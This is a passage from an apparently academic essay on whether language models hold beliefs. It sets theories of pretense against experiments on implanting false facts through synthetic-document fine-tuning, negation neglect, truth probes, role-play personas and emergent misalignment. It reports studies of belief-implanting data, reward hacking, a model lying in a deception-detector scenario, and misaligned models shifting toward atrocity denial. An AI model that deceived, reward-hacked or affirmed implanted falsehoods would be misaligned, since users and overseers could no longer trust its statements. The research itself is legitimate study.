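Phillips, Ong and colleagues (2015), in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, replicated the adult result but explained it differently. Participants also had to press a key when the character left, to show that they were paying attention. The timing of this check differed between conditions, and across 13 experiments these differences accounted for the crucial effect.

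FORRT's *The Social Sense*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication from 2018. This does not settle the dispute, because Phillips and colleagues agree that the effect occurs but disagree about its cause. At least one later experiment found an effect that the attention check could not explain. But *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* reports a contrary result from a study in which participants had to work out whether a character could see through a blindfold. Adults may pick up other people's beliefs in this way, but the evidence is weak.

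If they do, Perner's mental files offer the most specific explanation. Someone who keeps a file for another person's information could briefly use that file instead of her own to follow the ball. Perner already explains some infant behavior this way. On Leslie's account, the leak should not happen, because the other person's belief about the ball would be inside quotation marks.

For language models, the nearest evidence comes from putting a false claim in the prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one model write 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact in a set, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They gave the most effective prompt for each fact to Llama 3.3 70B, which applied the claims in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. But it often dropped them when told to answer according to what it actually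 believed, or when another model argued against them.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when Qwen3-8B's answers followed a false claim in its prompt, the model nearly always named the prompt as the source. They also used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely in the output. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a false claim than when it did not. So the claim influenced the model's answers without erasing information about its source or its falsity.

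This differs slightly from the leak that Kovács and colleagues looked for, because a prompt instructs the model to accept the claim, while the character's belief about the ball was irrelevant. In Steele and colleagues' main tests, models nearly always gave the cup's real color correctly despite Anna's conflicting belief. To detect a small leak, researchers would have to compare the probability the model assigns to the correct color with and without Anna in the text.

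### Learning falsehoods from fiction

People pick up false beliefs from stories. Liao and Gendler describe a study by Prentice and colleagues, who had people read a fictional story containing false claims, for instance that sunlight benefits the skin and that most mental illnesses are contagious. Afterwards, readers were more inclined to believe these claims about the real world. In other research, a narrative influenced beliefs equally whether researchers presented it as a television drama or a news broadcast. Liao and Gendler cite similar findings by Marsh and colleagues.

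One explanation is that people believe what they read by default and need extra effort to reject it. A reader would then first add the claim to her own beliefs and remove it only if she made the effort, which reverses the order that Leslie, and Nichols and Stich, describe. Another possibility is that she quarantines the claim while reading and later forgets where she came across it. Nichols and Stich can explain this more easily than Leslie can. The contents of the Belief Box and the Possible World Box have the same form, so nothing in the claim itself would stop it from functioning as a belief later. On Leslie's account, the claim would somehow have to lose its quotation marks before it could function as a belief.

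Some of this learning is also sensible. Writers of realistic fiction usually get geography and everyday medicine right, because they mirror the real world wherever the plot doesn't require a change. A reader who learns from a novel that two cities are a day's drive apart will usually be right. Liao and Gendler note that the experiments used realistic stories, and that nobody comes to believe in dragons by reading fantasy. Prentice's readers may have followed a reasonable rule, trusting the background facts in a realistic story, when the story had been deliberately written to break it.

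### How deeply models believe implanted facts

The strongest leaks in language models come from training. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers have a model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and then train a model on them. Slocum and colleagues did this for 24 false claims, usually with 40,000 documents about the claim and as many ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from invented recent events to gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

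They tested how deeply the model believed each fact in three ways:

- *Generality.* Does the model use the fact in tasks that never mention it? For the cake temperature, they asked for bakery safety rules and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
- *Robustness.* Does the model stick to the fact when told that someone trained it on something false, or when another model argues with it?
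- *Internal representation.* Do the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements? The researchers used *truth probes*, linear probes that they trained to separate true statements from false ones.

The more plausible facts did well on all three, while the least plausible ones were fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Extra reasoning seldom helped a second model, Qwen3-32B, correct itself. This model switched between the false and the true version in at most about 10% of its reasoning.

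A stricter version of the probe test gave a less favorable result. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction in its activations that would distinguish the false ones. They found one that identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible. The direction may partly reflect oddities in how the synthetic documents were written, so this result does not show that the model disbelieved those facts. A limitation of the ordinary truth probes is that they also classified most claims from persuasive prompts as true, although the model often abandoned those claims under pressure.

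A system relies on its own beliefs when it reasons and acts, so it matters whether implanted facts affect its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false answers to factual questions and compared them with models trained on true answers. When asked directly, the models trained on false answers chose them 95.8% to 100% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, the training raised the share of choices based on the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

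Slocum and colleagues' models relied on implanted facts more consistently, perhaps because the training documents were varied. When they reduced this variety, the models still gave the false answer to direct questions but used it less in answering indirect ones. Direct questions can therefore make an implanted belief look deeper than it is.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described *reward hacking* as compatible with good behavior. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work. The training was meant to keep a model that learned to do this from going on to misbehave more broadly, but it failed to do so.

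### Training on text marked as false

We might expect a careful human reader to ignore a document that opens with a warning that it is false. Slocum and colleagues added such warnings to their training documents, some of which identified the specific false claims. The warnings reduced the models' belief in the least plausible claims and had little or no effect on their belief in the others. Yet the models easily recognized the same documents as untrustworthy when the researchers asked about them directly.

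Harry Mayne and colleagues named this effect *negation neglect*. In their best-known example, models trained on thousands of documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics came to believe he had won, although each document came between strongly worded statements that this had never happened. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B and added other subjects, most of them invented. The table shows how often the trained model answered as if the claims were false.

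| Subject of the training documents | No marking | Marked as false | No marking, edited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The marking made almost no difference except in the dentist case, where the model did worse with it. Penman suggests that the warning may have had little effect because it was short compared with the document. Training adjusts the weights to make each word of the document more predictable, and most of the words describe Sheeran's victory as a fact.

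Negation neglect may have another cause. Steele and colleagues found that models encode an attributed value in much the same way as a real one and select between them when a question arrives. This works as long as the text is available. After training, a model asked who won the race has no text in which to look up the warning. Nobody has tested whether the routers play any part in negation neglect, but a system that separates attributed from real contents mainly when it is asked a question would be vulnerable to it.

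### Storing the frame with the content

The last column of the table shows that a model's weights can store the fact that something is fictional. Penman trained small networks to edit the changes that each document makes to the weights during training. The networks learned to make the resulting model answer as the original model does when told that the content is fictional. Penman then used the networks, without further adjustment, on documents about new subjects. These documents carried no warnings, but the resulting models usually described the claims as fictional.

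In another version, the models learned a more specific frame, which attributed the documents to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They mentioned this source in 79% of the answers that rejected claims about the dentist and never in answers to unrelated questions. Penman tested these methods only on an 8-billion-parameter model, so they may not work as well on larger ones.

Slocum and colleagues found a simpler way to prevent belief. They trained a model on conversations in which it was told that a set of claims was false but that it must pretend they were true. When they removed these instructions, the model did not believe the claims. Adding a similar instruction to documents instead of conversations weakened belief but did not fully prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, separate from how it usually answers.

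Nichols and Stich's account best describes leaks through training. The claim about Sheeran keeps the same content, but its role changes from affecting answers about the document in the prompt to affecting answers about the world. Leslie's account better describes what Penman's method adds, which is a mark that stays with a claim wherever the system later uses it. Ordinary training on a text labeled false does not reliably attach such a mark.

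The comparison with people who learn falsehoods from fiction has limits. Prentice's participants read a single story, while the model learned from thousands of documents. A reader can also stop to think about whether to believe a sentence, and may remember that it came from a novel, but training on a document involves no such step. Warnings seem to help people in some cases. Liao and Gendler cite a study in which an anti-smoking message shown before a film canceled the film's effect on young people's intention to smoke. In some ways, a person reading a story is more like a model with the story in its prompt than a model trained on it, and models handle warnings well when they are in the prompt.

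### When training weakens the separation

Training can also break down the separation within a single context. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact in the prompt before the document. Then they put a new false fact in the prompt and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the model did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

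The Jacobian lens no longer showed the model registering these facts as false. The model also invented supporting details and dismissed the true version as outdated. But it gave in to objections more readily than models trained on a single fact, so it held the new facts less firmly. The researchers later rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt. Its answers after that are harder to interpret, because it may have learned only to keep quiet about the source.

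Models that were each trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether various things were real, including famous fictional places such as Hogwarts and made-up names that the models had never seen. The model trained on thousands of facts in its prompt kept most of this ability. Of these experiments, the single-fact training comes closest to producing Leslie's representational abuse, because the damage spread beyond the one false fact that each model had learned.

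## Role-play and what a model itself treats as true

Someone who says that a language model "believes" something may mean any of three things. Suppose a user asks a model to speak as Charles Darwin in a fantasy novel set in 1882. In the novel, invisible spirits carry light from the sun to the earth, but Darwin has never heard of them. He thinks, as scientists of his day commonly did, that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. The question of what carries light through space now has three answers:

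- *Story facts.* Spirits carry it.
- *The persona's belief.* The aether carries it. A persona is a character in whose voice a model speaks, here Darwin.
- *What the model relies on across contexts.* Light needs nothing to carry it. The model gives this answer to a physics student, and uses it to correct an essay or program a simulation of sunlight.

Only the last of these could be the model's own belief. A model that writes the novel well will have Darwin talk about the aether and the narrator talk about spirits, and we can't infer from either how it would answer the student.

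Experiments often don't separate the three. The reality router, for example, selects the color that Anna's cup has in the story, but the model had no belief about that cup before reading the story. If the prompt began "In reality, spirits carry light", a capable model would probably answer a question about that text with "spirits" too. To test a model's own belief, researchers need a question that the model already learned to answer in training. They can then see what happens to that answer when the model speaks as someone who disagrees with it.

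### Truth probes and Alice's opinion

One way to do this is with a truth probe. Researchers usually train it on plain statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", so that true ones get high scores. But true statements are also more likely to occur in ordinary text, and most speakers would agree with them, so a probe could score well by tracking either of these properties instead of truth. The difference matters when the model speaks as Darwin, who would accept some false statements.

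An early method tried to find a model's knowledge without telling the probe which statements were true. Collin Burns and colleagues called it *contrast-consistent search*. It uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two versions, the method looks for a probe that minimizes the sum, over all questions, of

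[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe gives one of the answers a probability near zero. Burns and colleagues thought few features of a model other than its knowledge would meet both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet these conditions. For example, a probe could set p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Both terms would then be zero, even though the probe's output would not depend on which answer is true.

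They also showed that this happens in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Many of the resulting probes detected the added word and did no better than chance on the reviews. In another version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes then tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

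The worry that truth probes pick up a simulated speaker's view comes from this result. It is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Farquhar and colleagues note in a footnote, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer. A further experiment avoided this problem by leaving out Alice's opinion on the final example. Earlier examples showed that she deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer, while other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct one.

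Most recent studies give the probe labeled examples, and such probes did well in all of these experiments. Labels keep the probe from picking up on "Banana" and "Shed" instead of truth, because those words do not correlate with truth. But if the speaker in the labeled examples is always right, labels alone do not keep the probe from picking up on the speaker's opinion.

### Conversations that reverse the scores

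In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using labeled yes-or-no questions about science and about the model itself. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's scores reversed too, so wrong answers now scored as true. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give.

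To correct this, the researchers trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to separate true answers from expected ones. They then inserted long conversations before the questions. One was written by another system, but Gemma processed it as if Gemma had taken part. In it, the model's turns describe the power of chakras and end with the model calling itself a god. After this conversation, the new probe still classified general science questions correctly, but its scores reversed on questions about chakras. Gemma's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

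In a conversation about the model's consciousness, the probe's scores also reversed. The true answers are less clear here, but a follow-up experiment is informative whatever they are. Two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the probe's scores tracked the role, and that the model's knowledge had probably not changed.

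Truth scores hardly changed when a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one. After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the model still represented the usual facts about the sun as true. Explicitly framing content as fiction seems to prevent the shift in truth scores that occurs in first-person conversations.

These experiments show that a truth probe can follow a persona even after researchers have trained the probe to ignore one kind of pretense. They don't show that the model uses this information in its activations to choose an answer, because the probe was applied at the word "Yes" or "No", after the answer was already in the text.

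### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black made a more systematic comparison in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026). They used 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they generated 120 *era-believed* statements, which are false claims the person would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They compared these with 120 *era-false* statements, which are false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, a difference between them should come from the persona's opinion.

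They changed the models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, in five ways:

1. *Prompting.* An instruction tells the model that it is Darwin, how he writes and what he cannot know.
2. *Biographical examples.* The prompt contains up to 32 questions with answers about the person's life, without the name.
3. *Fine-tuning on a character.* The researchers train the model on 300 answers that another model wrote in character.
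4. *Open Character Training.* They write a short description of the character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train it on self-descriptions in character.
5. *Emergent misalignment.* They train the model on harmful medical advice. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that narrow training of this sort can make a model misbehave in many unrelated situations.

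Prompting and fine-tuning produced convincing characters. Llama identified itself as the assigned persona, such as Darwin, in 100% of answers after prompting and 98% after fine-tuning. The biographical examples led it to do so only half the time, mostly with famous people.

A truth probe showed little change in what models treated as true when they were given a persona prompt. The prompt lowered the raw scores of every type of statement, including obvious truths, partly because its format affects the scores. Scores fell less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones with all 15 personas, a difference the researchers call a *protection gap*. But the era-believed statements stayed close to the other falsehoods and did not reach the true statements.

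In one comparison on Llama, the gap was only partly about the persona. Biographical examples about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, but examples from other people's lives also produced a gap of 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts 0.33. Much of the gap may reflect a general shift toward old-fashioned ideas. In Qwen, only examples about the right person produced a gap.

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the truth probe was only detecting the persona's opinion. They trained a second probe, which distinguished era-believed statements from era-false ones with 95% accuracy. The two probes' directions in the activations were almost exactly at right angles. So the model has information about which falsehoods people used to accept, but the truth probe does not depend on it in this case.

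The researchers adapted two of the belief-depth tests from Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted facts. In the first, they wrote the character's claim into the model's previous reply and had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama defended claims that people in the character's era believed only 14% of the time after fine-tuning on a character, and less often after prompting. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character.

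That alone could be good acting, since the prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But when a claim that the persona believed is still true today, the fine-tuned models defended it 65% of the time. Darwin would have been about equally sure of both kinds of claim, so a model that relied only on his beliefs should have defended both about equally often. The models' information about what is true today seems to affect which of Darwin's beliefs they give up when playing him. This resembles the curse of knowledge, in which people who know where Vicki's violin is are more likely to expect her to look there.

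Role-play through prompting is therefore much like a child's pretense. The child talks into the banana while still knowing it is a banana, and the model talks about the aether without representing it as much more true than before. In both cases, the pretend content strongly affects behavior within the game and has little effect elsewhere. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because we know the child could eat the banana a moment later, but all the tests of the prompted model took place while the persona prompt was still present.

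This is hard to reconcile with the conversations that reversed Gemma's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues usually placed the statements in the user's turn but got similar results when they placed them in the model's, so the difference does not seem to come from where the researchers read the activations. Perhaps it matters that Gemma's conversations already contained many claims in the model's own voice, whereas the Darwin prompt only described a character. The studies also used different models and topics. Giving Llama the chakra conversation and Gemma the Darwin prompt would help separate these explanations.

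### Prompts that a model does not drop

A model that says something false while playing a role may not be lying, just as an actor who says false lines on stage is not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, because a lie detector for models needs examples in which a model says something it believes to be false. Researchers often try to get such examples by giving the model a part to play, such as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. In this scenario, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and racing pulse, as a novelist would.

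When the researchers followed such scenarios with "You can stop roleplaying now", Gemini almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when the prompt told it that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept this identity under ordinary questioning and usually gave it up only when faced with strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect.

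Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt may really have changed what the model believed about itself. This is plausible because a model has little evidence about which model it is apart from its training and its prompt. The prompt's claim could also easily have been true, unlike the novel's claims about spirits. If Smith and colleagues are right, a statement in a prompt can sometimes change what the model relies on, at least for the rest of that conversation. The prompt's wording and plausibility then matter as much as whether the information is in a prompt.

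### Training that moves the truth scores

Training can have a larger effect than prompting. To compare different trained models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each probe's scores:

z = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is a statement's raw score, F is the average score of false statements and T is the average score of true ones, so a typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. The second column of the table shows how far training moved false statements along this scale. The other columns show how often the model defended a false claim and how often it reasoned from that claim when answering a later question.

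| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two cover era-believed statements, and the figure for Open Character Training is only how much further these moved than era-false statements did. The emergent misalignment row covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. In Qwen, the three shifts were smaller but in the same order, at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

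Open Character Training made models more like someone who shares Darwin's worldview. Unlike prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, it also lowered Llama's scores for some modern truths that people in the personas' eras had rejected. In a separate test, the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But the researchers still told the trained model to be Darwin during testing, so we do not know how much of this would remain if it were helping a student with physics.

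The result for emergent misalignment is more surprising. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave harmful answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but its activations for false statements about the Holocaust and other atrocities had moved more than a quarter of the way toward those for true statements. Its activations for simple factual errors, such as a wrong capital city, hardly moved. The model had not been asked to play a character who denies atrocities, so it had no role-play prompt to set aside.

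Several checks support this finding. A Qwen model trained on insecure code showed a similar but smaller shift. The amount of training does not explain the shift. When the researchers trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same settings as for the medical advice, her era's false beliefs moved by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for atrocity claims after the medical training. The shift also remained when they scored the misaligned model with the original model's probe, and for atrocity denial in Llama it rose from 0.29 to 0.48.

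The researchers also argue that emergent misalignment changes the direction in the activations that separates true from false. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between the old and new directions was 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.97 after fine-tuning on a character, but these figures come from different layers. At the later layer, the similarity was 0.82 after fine-tuning on a character and only 0.40 after Open Character Training. The direction can therefore change a great deal without a similarly large change in which statements look true, so the shifts in the table are better evidence of a changed worldview.

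### Where probes and behavior disagree

The truth scores and the behavioral tests support the same broad conclusion about ordinary role-play, but they often differ in detail. After Open Character Training, Llama defended false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, though its truth scores had moved less than half as far. Someone who looked only at behavior would conclude that the two kinds of training had about equally deep effects.

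The misaligned models show the opposite problem with relying on probes. They defended and reasoned from false claims on every topic, including simple facts whose truth scores had barely changed. Across 13 topics, the size of the shift in truth score did not reliably predict how often a model defended its claims, and it was unrelated to how often the model reasoned from them. The medical training may have made the models reluctant to back down from anything in their previous reply, in which case the challenge would measure that reluctance as well as belief. But reluctance cannot fully explain the results, because the misaligned Llama defended harmful falsehoods 56% of the time and ordinary truths only 35%.

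For single statements, the probes' truth scores did predict whether models fine-tuned on a character would defend the statement. These models defended statements with fairly low scores about 7% of the time and those with fairly high scores about 27% of the time. The correlation was weak (0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 personas. The misaligned model showed no such relation.

The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. The researchers trained it on simple facts, but "Joseph Stalin was a great leader" is partly a value judgment. A model that has become more willing to say such things might represent them as more likely or more acceptable, but not as more accurate. The defended claims and the reasoning make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but they cannot rule it out.

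### Do measured beliefs predict what a model does?

A model's own belief should influence many different decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number can predict a model's decisions about a case. They used three tasks with 500 cases each. The model had to judge from medical data whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, identify the werewolf in a party game, or predict the result of a social science experiment.

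For each case, the researchers asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely the event was, and the rest asked for a decision. Some decisions were equivalent but worded differently. Testing a patient if the chance of disease is above a third, for example, is the same policy as treating a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or accepting a bet at two to one. They then assumed that a single degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision j,

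log[P(yes) / P(no)] = a(j) + b(j) · log[z / (1 − z)]

where a(j) reflects how readily the model says yes to that question and b(j), which must be positive, reflects how strongly the answer depends on z. The same z has to work for all the questions about a case, so the formula will fail if the model's answers do not hang together.

The researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. The answer to a single direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often required more certainty when a decision was framed as a bet.

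These results make it reasonable to say that capable models act on stable estimates, at least for single decisions of this type. They do not show whether the estimates belong to the model or to the character it is playing. In the werewolf game, the model judged the situation from one player's point of view, and a good actor playing a detective would also bet according to the detective's suspicions. Smolin and Wilder did not vary the persona. If the answers a model gave about the aether while playing Darwin also fit a single z, the method would have measured a coherent persona, and researchers would still have to check whether the same z predicted the model's answers outside the role.

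*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines models' internal activations instead. The researchers asked models questions such as "What is the capital of France?" after suggesting a false answer, such as New York. They copied the model's activations at various points in its reasoning into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. *Belief dominance* is the share of points at which an answer is present. The table gives the dominance of the correct answer minus that of the false one, so a negative figure means the false answer was present at more points.

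| What came before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The models gave more weight to the encyclopedia than to Reddit, as a reasonable reader would. They tended to give the dominant answer as their final one. To test whether this dominance influenced the choice, the researchers strengthened the answer the model had not chosen. This shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. In some cases the final answer changed too.

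But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as any representation that guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. By that definition, a child's thought that the banana is a telephone would be a belief. The instruction in the last row of the table, to treat the user as authoritative, had the largest effect of all, even though it is no evidence that New York is the capital of France. The study therefore shows that internal contents affect action, which matters for any account of belief, but it cannot distinguish a model that has come to take a claim as true from one that is only acting as if it were true.

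The models could also report these states to some extent. After seeing labeled examples, they classified an answer's dominance in their own activations as low, medium or high with 42% to 54% accuracy (chance was 33%). Each model did better with its own activations than with the other's. Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism would give people a similar ability, though the models could report pretend content this way just as well as a belief.

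### Player, author or realized character

Researchers disagree about how to describe a system that behaves like this. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest treating everything a chatbot says as role-play, so that we can use ordinary words such as "believes" for the character without attributing human characteristics to the model. On the strictest version of this view, the model has no opinion of its own about the aether. Its answers as Darwin and as a helpful assistant differ, but both are role-play.

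The two copies of a model that argued about consciousness fit this view well, because their truth scores changed with the speaker. The fine-tuned Darwin fits it less well, because something other than Darwin's opinions made it defend present-day truths more often than outdated errors. A defender of the strict view could reply that the assistant's role was interfering with Darwin's, or that a model can contain information without having an opinion, as an encyclopedia does. A defender who gives the first reply has to explain why the assistant's role still influences the model when it speaks as someone else.

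Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author. During its initial training on text, the model learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users usually talk to. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the underlying model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers discuss the beliefs of characters in a novel. An author's knowledge can also slip into a character's lines, which would explain why a model playing Darwin gives up the aether so easily.

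This view offers an explanation of emergent misalignment. Training that rewards harmful medical advice is evidence that the character giving it is malicious, and malicious characters also say terrible things about history. The view also explains why training on insecure code does not make a model broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because someone who complies with that request need not be malicious.

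Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's behavior or whether the underlying model has aims of its own. The truth scores could likewise reflect either the Assistant or the underlying model. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects an existing character, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. However, the probe might be measuring the opinions of a changed Assistant. Asking the misaligned model to play a careful historian would test this. If its scores for atrocity denial returned to normal, the change would be limited to the Assistant. If they stayed high, the change would affect what the model relies on whichever character it plays.

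The philosopher David Chalmers defends a third view. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". These terms let us discuss how a system behaves as if it had a belief without first settling whether the belief is genuine. Sturgeon and colleagues cite his 2025 paper of the same name for the difference between playing a role and *realizing* it. By this standard, the prompted Darwin is a played role, while the misaligned Llama is closer to a realized character because it needs no instruction to stay in character and its truth scores have also shifted.

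*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to have. Even ELIZA, a simple early chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. The tests of belief and action could exclude such systems, because ELIZA could not have made a consistent series of bets about kidney disease. They would not address the further objection that we eventually need to know whether a system has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

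Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not the model or the hardware. Smolin and Wilder found some support for this when they had two models reason about the same case several times and sampled several answers after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before, so the model's estimate was partly specific to each conversation. But answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions from another, which suggests that some of the estimate comes from the weights that all the conversations share. In the debate about consciousness, the truth scores switched back and forth between two personas within a single conversation, which is a different difficulty for Chalmers.

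## Whether such a mechanism would show that a model has beliefs of its own

A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone doesn't get confused, because she still believes that it is a banana. Language models can keep Anna's belief about the cup's color separate from its real color. This may seem to show that they too have beliefs of their own, since a system can keep someone else's belief separate only if it has something to keep it separate from.

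### From decoupling to belief

We can state the best argument for this conclusion in Leslie's terms:

1. A decoupled content is a copy of a representation that was not decoupled. The copy no longer has its usual reference, truth and effects.
2. A language model that handles "Anna believes the cup is blue" correctly has a decoupled content.
3. So the model also has representations that are not decoupled. These are primary representations, which describe the world directly and literally.
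4. A system's primary representations are its beliefs.
5. So the model has beliefs of its own.

The first premise fits a child who sees an empty cup, copies her representation of it and changes the copy, but it doesn't fit a model reading about Anna. According to Steele and colleagues, a belief that the text explicitly states goes directly into the shared value slot. The text supplies "blue" as part of Anna's belief, so the model doesn't have to represent the cup as blue before attributing that belief to her. People can also attribute a belief without first having it themselves. In Nichols and Stich's example, Jack the atheist works out what Pam believes about her friend's "Clear", although he has never had a belief about anyone's Clear and doesn't know what one is.

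A defender could reply that a system needs some ordinary representations, even if it doesn't have an original for every decoupled one. Counterfeit coins can exist only if there have been genuine ones, but a purse can contain only counterfeits because the genuine coins may all be elsewhere. Similarly, "blue" may have a meaning in Anna's belief only because some people use the word sincerely to describe blue things, and they could all be people who wrote the model's training text.

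Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a view of this type, which they call *bibliotechnism*. It holds that language models pass on content much as photocopiers and printing presses do. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view by showing how even new text could inherit its meaning from what people wrote, then raise the problem that models sometimes seem to refer to things no earlier text referred to. If so, a model may contribute some meaning of its own. But this evidence comes from how models use names, not from their ability to separate Anna's belief from reality.

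The second premise is ambiguous. A "decoupled" content might just be one that the model connects with Anna. The experiments support the premise in this sense, but it does not establish that the model has primary representations. For Leslie, a decoupled content has also lost its normal effects on the system's reasoning and action. To show this loss, a researcher would need to know what effects undecoupled contents have in the model, and so would already have to have found contents that the model takes to be true and relies on. The argument would then assume that the model has primary representations, which is what it was supposed to prove.

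The fourth premise is also doubtful. A car's fuel gauge has a state that literally describes the tank, but nobody thinks the gauge has beliefs. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, is a more interesting case. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes of its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited these activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A later version of the paper adds that the model relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb.

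Othello-GPT's representation of the board is about as good an example of a primary representation as we could hope to find in a transformer. But the model uses it only to predict legal moves, not to decide how to win or to answer questions about who is ahead. If a belief must be available for many kinds of reasoning and decision, the model does not believe that a given square is black, even though it represents the square as black and is not attributing that belief to someone else.

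### A record that files every claim under a speaker

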